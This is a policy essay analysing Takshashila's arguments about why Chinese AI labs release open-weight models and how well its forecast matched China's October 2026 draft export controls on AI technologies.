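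The fourth reason is state-backed capital. China has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, about three times what the US CHIPS Act allocated, and provincial governments cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training some models. Kotasthane and colleagues say the state can spend this much because of "financial repression", in which capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks and so give the state cheap money to direct. Companies then overinvest, as they did in solar panels and electric cars. By early 2026 they had registered 820 language models with the authorities, and prices fall towards zero in such a crowded market. Kewalramani made a similar argument about overcapacity in 2018, but in this paper the glut helps Chinese products abroad. Most of the money cited went into chips, however, so while the figures are evidence of the state's spending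 power, they don't establish who paid for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, or for Kimi.

The last reason is demand for Chinese infrastructure. More AI use means more demand for electricity, data centres and hardware, and China controls over 80 per cent of every stage of solar panel manufacturing. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, says that open models create demand for training and inference, which his company sells through its cloud. Its cloud revenue grew by 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers building on Qwen, but Qwen also runs on Amazon's servers, and the figure does not separate Qwen users from other customers. Tsai distinguishes companies like Alibaba from pure model developers, who struggle to make money from open models, so the infrastructure argument fits Alibaba much better than it fits DeepSeek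 or Moonshot.

### Conflicting premises

Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reasons conflict. If training is cheap, companies can afford to give models away without state support, but the state capital argument depends on training costs being substantial. The prestige argument also implies a deliberate strategy, which overinvestment does not require. They argue that both reasons in each pair can be partly true. Cheap techniques reduce the cost and subsidies help cover the rest, and Beijing can exploit free model releases that it did not initiate. They see no conflict between undercutting American labs and selling infrastructure, which together take revenue from competitors and build China's own.

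The 2026 paper concludes that open release is "overdetermined", meaning that it has more reasons behind it than it needs and should survive the loss of any one. That overstates how durable it is. Evidence that training costs little weakens the case that subsidies matter, so low costs and subsidies are not independent reasons. The reasons also belong to different actors. Alibaba wants cloud customers, Liang wants respect and Xi wants influence, and each could stop supporting open release while the others' reasons still held.

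### Does a shortage of chips explain it?

Another common explanation is that American export controls leave Chinese labs without enough chips to serve their users, so they publish the weights and let others run the models. Kotasthane and colleagues call this a myth. They accept Amit Kumar's point that a lab can stockpile chips for training but needs more of them for inference as its users grow, and that Chinese companies struggle to match American fleets of around a million processors. But they argue that Chinese cloud providers have built more capacity than they need, and that older chips handle ordinary requests well enough.

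The paper's better argument is that a shortage of chips doesn't explain which companies release the most models. If scarcity drove open release, the companies with the fewest chips would publish their models and those with the most would sell access. But Alibaba has the most computing power in China and also releases the most open models, while smaller start-ups have often tried to keep theirs closed. Meta, which faced no export controls, also released open weights.

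Moonshot is a harder case for Kotasthane and colleagues. It launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions on 19 July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Their paper came out less than three weeks later but does not discuss the halt. They attribute a similar freeze at DeepSeek in January 2025 to poor planning for a viral surge. TechNode's *Kimi K3 overwhelms capacity just days after launch, suspends new consumer subscriptions* (2026) gives some support to the same explanation for K3, since demand exceeded Moonshot's expectations.

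But Moonshot had been short of capacity for months. After it released K2.5 early in the year, API quotas quickly tightened and some business clients committed tens of millions of dollars to secure priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). If China had plenty of suitable chips idle, Moonshot should have been able to rent them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and much of the spare capacity may be too old or too scattered to run it well.

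The halt does not prove that scarcity caused the release, because Moonshot had published K2's weights a year earlier and released K3's on 27 July as planned. Still, Alibaba's behaviour shows only that a company can have other reasons for openness, not what Moonshot's motives were. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive, because outside hosts supply capacity that the developer lacks, but does not fully explain it. Chan's explanation fits the evidence better than calling the shortage a myth. Meinhardt and colleagues likewise found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai work under tighter limits than Alibaba.

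### Six loops and three thresholds

Kotasthane and colleagues mapped the reasons in a cause-and-effect diagram to work out when Beijing might reverse course. The diagram has reinforcing loops, in which an effect strengthens its own cause, and balancing loops, in which an effect eventually holds the process back.

| Loop | Type | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | Reinforcing | Labs build on one another's releases, which makes the next release cheaper |
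| Falling prices | Reinforcing | Good free models weaken rivals' pricing power and push more labs to release theirs |
| Cloud revenue | Reinforcing | Developers who use free models rent cloud capacity, and the income pays for more models |
| Industrial data | Reinforcing | Factories that use the models produce data that improves later ones |
| Capital exhaustion | Balancing | Weak labs run out of money, and competition to release models eases |
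| Government pressure | Balancing | Success abroad gives Beijing security, diplomatic and commercial reasons to restrict exports |

They judged that the reinforcing loops were stronger in August 2026 and that three thresholds, crossed roughly in order, would change the balance. In their view, the market must first consolidate from hundreds of labs into five to eight large companies, because Beijing can coordinate five firms but not seven hundred. Consolidation was under way, and American chip controls were speeding it up by raising costs for the weakest labs.

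The next condition is customer lock-in, which means foreign developers depend so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving would cost more than staying. If Beijing restricted models before then, developers would switch to other open models and Alibaba would lose their business. Once developers were locked in, Alibaba could move them to paid access. About 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen models, but Kotasthane and colleagues recognise that this is not the same as lock-in.

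The third threshold is saturation, the point at which China would gain almost nothing from further releases because American labs had lost most of their pricing power and open models from other countries kept up the pressure on them. That had not happened, since businesses still paid a premium for the best American models.

Even then, the value of a restriction would depend on the "compensation delay", the time other countries' labs need to replace the missing Chinese models. If they needed only months, China would lose customers without gaining leverage. A delay of 12 to 18 months would give it real bargaining power, especially over developing countries. But the third threshold, saturation, requires strong open models from outside China, which would make the delay short. Once that threshold was met, withholding Chinese models might therefore achieve little.

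### The forecast for late 2028

Kotasthane and colleagues expected gradual restrictions that would keep foreign developers attached to Chinese models while holding back the best ones. They described four forms:

- **Delayed release.** Companies sell a new frontier model through APIs and cloud services first, and publish the weights six months later.
- **Capability threshold.** Models above a certain size or ability need a commercial licence for use outside China, while smaller ones stay free.
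- **Channel-conditioned release.** Companies publish a model that reasons well but reserve other abilities, such as using tools or handling images, for their API.
- **Tiered access.** Members of WAICO and other Chinese-led groups get technical help, evaluation access and computing partnerships.

Companies might release models late or only through certain channels for purely commercial reasons, so an observer would need to know who made the decision before counting either as evidence that the forecast was correct.

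The late 2028 date is a judgement and does not follow from the diagram, which shows the direction of each effect but not its strength or speed. Kotasthane and colleagues say that consolidation had begun and that lock-in would take another 12 to 18 months at current growth rates, which points to a date between August 2027 and February 2028. Late 2028 allows extra time for saturation, which they call the most uncertain of the three, but they do not estimate how long it will take.

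A reader of Kotasthane's shorter version, in RSJ's *#356 When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?*, objected that the thresholds describe "conditions ripening, not a decision maturing". The reader argued that if nobody in Beijing designed the open-weight boom, nobody can be expected to end it on schedule. The objection is fair, but a government can act before the thresholds are met. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July report in the Financial Times that the commerce ministry was asking AI companies whether foreigners should remain free to download their weights. By October, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

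### Chips, models and advice to India

Takshashila advises India to use several model ecosystems without depending on any of them. Chinese models are already attractive there, and one venture investor said start-ups were using them to cut costs by "an order of magnitude". Kotasthane and colleagues want India to build its own strength in a few areas, including applications, data, fine-tuning for particular fields and the design of chips that run AI on local devices.

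The advice builds on Takshashila's April 2026 brief, *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, which argues that withholding advanced chips no longer keeps China from developing AI. American controls kept Chinese manufacturers behind the leading edge, perhaps by two to three years. But Chinese labs made up for weaker chips with abundant energy, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce, and DeepSeek and Kimi became competitive. The brief also acknowledges that some Chinese companies are probably short of computing power, a more cautious position than the August paper's.

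DeepSeek and Kimi are weaker evidence for this than they appear. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until 2023. Kratsios alleges that Moonshot acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. If he is right, K3 shows that Chinese labs can get around the controls, not that they can do without the chips. Distilling American models would also let a Chinese lab benefit indirectly from the chips used to train them. The controls have failed to keep China far behind, but the halt to K3 subscriptions suggests that they still limit how many people a Chinese company can serve.

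The brief rules out Huawei's AI chips for India on security grounds but calls DeepSeek and Qwen useful "inputs", because Indian companies can run them on other hardware and correct censorship by fine-tuning. But for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, it recommends that India control both the models and the machines, since some hidden triggers can survive fine-tuning. It also recommends that India resist any coalition that would restrict open models, and fund software that makes it easier to switch from Nvidia's chips to others. American supply has been unreliable too. A rule issued in January 2025 would have capped India's chip imports, and Washington withdrew it four months later.

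Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that free Chinese models create their own form of dependence. She compares them with telecoms, where cheap state credit helped Huawei and ZTE build networks that poorer countries later found hard to replace. A country can keep the weights it has downloaded forever, but it will need the next release, and it may come to rely on Chinese chips, cloud services and training. When DeepSeek released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. The licence for Moonshot's K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company. Sharma accepts that the dependence is still shallow, since a ministry can switch to an American model within months and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days.

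India's exclusion of Huawei protects it from much of what Sharma describes, but India still depends on the next Chinese release. The April brief assumed that India would get open Chinese models whether China built them on American chips or its own. Four months later, Kotasthane and colleagues forecast that Beijing would start withholding the best ones. They expect labs elsewhere to fill the gap, but estimate that this could take up to 18 months. An Indian company would manage the wait more easily if it had already tested its products on another model.

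## How Takshashila reads China's AI rules and export controls

China regulated what AI models could tell its citizens several years before it tried to control which models left the country. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values" and use lawfully obtained training data. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. Another rule, in force since September 2025, requires AI services to label their output visibly and in the file's metadata, and platforms to check for the labels.

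These duties apply to services inside China, so they don't cover a copy of the same model running in Bengaluru. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, Kotasthane (2026) saw this as a reason for Beijing to restrict exports. He said a downloaded Chinese model will answer questions about Tiananmen Square that the version deployed in China blocks, which makes open weights "a narrative threat" to the Party. But in its own April brief, Takshashila advised Indian companies to correct censorship by fine-tuning, which would be unnecessary if downloading a model removed it. The motive is also hard to confirm. When the commerce ministry explained its export proposals in October, it cited security and misuse, though officials would be unlikely to admit that they feared uncensored answers.

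Takshashila has also followed narrower rules. In May 2025 China's education ministry issued guidelines on generative AI in schools, which bar primary pupils from using open-ended text generators on their own and give older students more freedom. Shobhankita Reddy covered them that month in Technopolitik, the newsletter of the High-Tech Geopolitics programme, under the subtitle "developing an AI-native and tech-literate generation", which emphasises skills rather than the prohibitions. In February 2026 Reddy and four colleagues published a wider survey, *State of AI Governance, 2025*.

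### AI Plus

The most ambitious domestic policy of the period is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025), a plan for spreading AI through the economy. China later took its "AI+" label to the United Nations. The directive is addressed to provincial governments and central ministries, whose officials must find ways to get companies and public services to use AI. It names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation.

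The directive calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035, China should have fully entered a stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The directive does not specify whether the rate is a share of companies, households, devices sold or something else, and a phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never uses the assistant. Officials therefore have an incentive to count generously, as Kewalramani's 2018 account of command innovation would predict.

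AI Plus also supports an open-source ecosystem, because free models make adoption cheaper. The industrial data loop in the August paper by Kotasthane and colleagues depends on the same link between free models and adoption, since factories that use AI produce data for better models. Any export control that discouraged Chinese companies from publishing their models would work against AI Plus.

### Manus and the outflow of technology

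Manus, a Chinese start-up, was a recent example of what Beijing wanted to prevent. It released a popular AI agent in spring 2025 and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer. In December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. Rong (2026) argues in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* that the case pushed Beijing towards standing rules. A State Council regulation on outward investment, in force since 1 July, controls what companies do with their staff and shares, and the export catalogue specifies which technologies they may not freely take abroad.

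In July, Kotasthane said Beijing had issued three decrees in a few months that made it very difficult to invest outside China, and had justified them on vague national security grounds. He called China "anything but open" a week after Xi had praised open source in Shanghai. The decrees were better evidence of China's openness than the speech was.

### The draft catalogue of 16 October

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries opened a consultation on adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, the country's list of technologies whose export is prohibited or restricted. In the same announcement, they ordered companies to register exports of those technologies from that day, before any change to the catalogue.

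China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) listed 23 additions in AI, 12 in solar manufacturing and five in biomedicine, and invited comments until 15 November. Companies would be barred from exporting 14 prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export 26 restricted ones. The size and computing limits appear only in the announcement's first annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out item by item.

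| Technology | Proposed treatment | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Large models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | The data, at any size |
| Large models trained on "important data" | Restricted | The data, at any size |
| The largest and most capable models | Restricted | Any one of: 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters, a place in the global top ten |
| Advanced agents | Restricted | Performance, such as planning 20 steps or coordinating 60 agents |
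| Advanced agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | The same performance, plus the use |
| AI chip design | Restricted | 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | The function |

Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) also gives the limit of 2 trillion parameters. Rong lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as above it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but by Rong's account it ranks in the world's top ten, which would be enough to bring it under the controls. Token Runner names no models because the ministry named none. That caution is sensible for the ranking test, because the annex refers to "mainstream" public evaluations at the time of export without saying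 which ones. A model can lead one evaluation and do poorly on another, as Kimi K3 has, so officials would have to choose which to use.

The fixed numbers will soon be out of date. The ministry says in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026) that it will remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. The ranking test does not need revising in this way, because a model stops qualifying once ten others rank above it.

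The data tests leave the authorities more discretion than a parameter count does. China's Data Security Law of 2021 reserves "core data" for information bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and major public interests. "Important data" is a wider class, whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. Even a small model trained on hospital or power grid records might therefore need a licence. Developers seldom publish their training data, so a foreign customer usually can't tell what a model was trained on, and the tests depend on the developer's records and on how officials classify them.

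### Access to a model and transfer of a model

Most foreign users of Chinese AI would notice no change from the revised export catalogue. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue* that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A person in Mumbai who types a question into a Chinese app, or a company that uses the API, receives answers but not the technology, so neither use counts as exporting the model. Running a lightweight version on a phone or laptop doesn't count either.

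Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export. A Chinese company can get an automatic licence if the servers belong to its own overseas cloud. An Indian bank that wanted Alibaba to install an unpublished model in the bank's own data centre would have no assurance of a licence.

The controls don't cover technology that is already public through open release or academic papers, so the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro remain free to copy. A future open-weight release of a model above the limits would need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, more or less as soon as the company reports the export. ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model, so the exemption for public technology doesn't cover it.

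The ministry worded the exemption for websites and APIs to apply to companies that use *restricted* models, but the draft bans models that are trained on core data "and then offered as a service". A company with such a model could not safely assume that selling access abroad would be legal.

### Registration before the rules are final

The registration duty has applied since 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers selling a listed technology to a foreign party, licensing it for use abroad, and transferring ownership or control of it to a foreign party, as Manus's owners tried to do. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must report who is sending and receiving the technology, its destination, its purpose and the expected price. Exports already under way on 16 October must also be registered, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export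 Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

The first reported registrations came within a week. Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is "China's AI Ban" About?* (2026), a post by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had registered and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange the next day that it had registered some of its models for both purposes. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), so the claim that it registered rests on the Yuyuan Tantian post. "Cleared" is too strong a word for either company, because registration is a report to the ministry, and DeepSeek's models had been available abroad for years without it.

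The ministry had not published a final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked its publications. The official notice sets no date, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters China could finish the catalogue before 2027 and publish guidance on implementation afterwards.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that the draft is fairer than American policy because it does not sort countries by sensitivity, as the US did in January 2025 when it limited exports of chips and some model weights. Yet the ministry also sorts countries into groups, by offering "more convenience and support" for exports among members of WAICO, Xi's AI cooperation body. This preferential treatment is milder than an American ban. Kotasthane had called WAICO the Belt and Road Initiative for AI, after China's overseas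 infrastructure programme, and said its members were already in China's strategic circle.

### Four responses from Takshashila

Takshashila's researchers responded quickly. The institution's AI research home page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists an explainer by Bharath Reddy from two days after the announcement and three more pieces by mid-November, all with headlines that state their main argument. In the Indian Express on 20 October, Reddy called the order "a switch, not a wall". Arindam Goswami, an analyst in the same programme, published *You cannot embargo a download* on 27 October. On 18 November, three days after the consultation closed, he advised readers to "ignore the list, watch the registration requirement".

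The image of a switch fits the draft's treatment of open releases. They would receive licences automatically, but once the licensing system takes effect, the ministry could start to examine them one by one. The image does not fit malicious-code tools, defence agents and models trained on core data, which the draft would block. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke took much the same view as Reddy's headline, writing that Beijing was not shutting off the outflow but was making clear that it could. Her agreement lends the reading some support because she writes from outside India's policy debate, though both were responding to the same ministry statement.

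Goswami's first headline is true of every model already published, and the ministry acknowledges this by leaving public technology out of the catalogue. The headline is less reassuring about future models. If Moonshot never releases the weights of Kimi K3's successor, companies won't be able to download them, and those that built products on the old version will slowly fall behind.

The advice to watch the registrations is good. They have legal force, whereas the list is still a draft, and officials will learn from them which companies export what, to whom and at what price, before anyone decides how strict the licensing should be. But the list matters too, because companies have to register only the technologies on it. If the ministries lowered the limit from 2 trillion parameters to 500 billion, many more companies would have to report.

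### Scoring the August forecast

Kotasthane and colleagues expected Beijing to begin restricting its open models around late 2028. The draft came ten weeks after their paper, about two years earlier than they expected. None of their three conditions had been met: the market had not shrunk to a handful of companies, foreign developers were not locked in to Chinese clouds, and American labs could still charge a premium.

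On 23 July Kotasthane, the August paper's lead author, had predicted that the Party would impose export controls on frontier open-weight models "before January 1, 2028", and had called the prediction falsifiable. The August paper gave a later date. If the ministries finish the catalogue on the schedule Reuters reported, his July prediction will have come true a year before its deadline, and the August date will be less accurate.

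There were signs that the government was moving sooner. Tan (2026) wrote on 18 July, in *China wants the world to use its AI*, that regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. In October, AsiaOne recalled that Reuters had named Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among the companies consulted and had said the talks covered unreleased models. Yuyuan Tantian has since disclosed that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of 2026. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said that companies had seen a version months earlier and had won changes to it. Kotasthane and colleagues cited a report of the July talks but treated them as an early sign of a distant decision.

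Takshashila's diagram largely leaves out another cause of the draft, Beijing's concern about AI-enabled hacking. In the diagram, pressure on Beijing grows as Chinese models succeed abroad. But the commerce ministry stressed the danger of AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, and Reuters linked Beijing's worry to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A government with that fear has no reason to wait for customers to become dependent before acting.

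The paper did much better on the form of the controls than on their timing.

| Form forecast in August | What the October draft contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies sell access first and publish weights six months later | No compulsory delay, and automatic licences for open releases | Not in the draft |
| Models above a certain size or ability need a commercial licence for use abroad | Models above set limits need a government export licence | Close |
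| Companies publish a model but keep some abilities for their API | API access stays free and agent technology faces separate limits, but nothing requires companies to hold abilities back | Partial |
| Members of WAICO and similar groups get better access | More convenience and support for exports among WAICO members | Close |

The capability threshold is the most accurate of these predictions, although the paper described a licence from the developer and the draft requires one from the state. Kotasthane's July list was closer still, naming licensing requirements, parameter thresholds and restrictions by use, all of which are in the draft. Neither forecast mentioned training data, which can make even a small model subject to controls. The forecasts deserve moderate credit, because the American rule of January 2025 had already shown how a government might control the weights of advanced models,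 and the July reports were about limiting only the best ones.

The late 2028 date could still prove right if the event is defined more strictly, as Beijing stopping an open model from being released abroad. Beijing is building the means to restrict open models but has not yet used them to do this, and DeepSeek and MiniMax went ahead with their releases within days of the announcement. If Beijing refused a licence for an open release, or delayed one for a long time without explanation, that would show that the restriction Kotasthane and colleagues described had begun.
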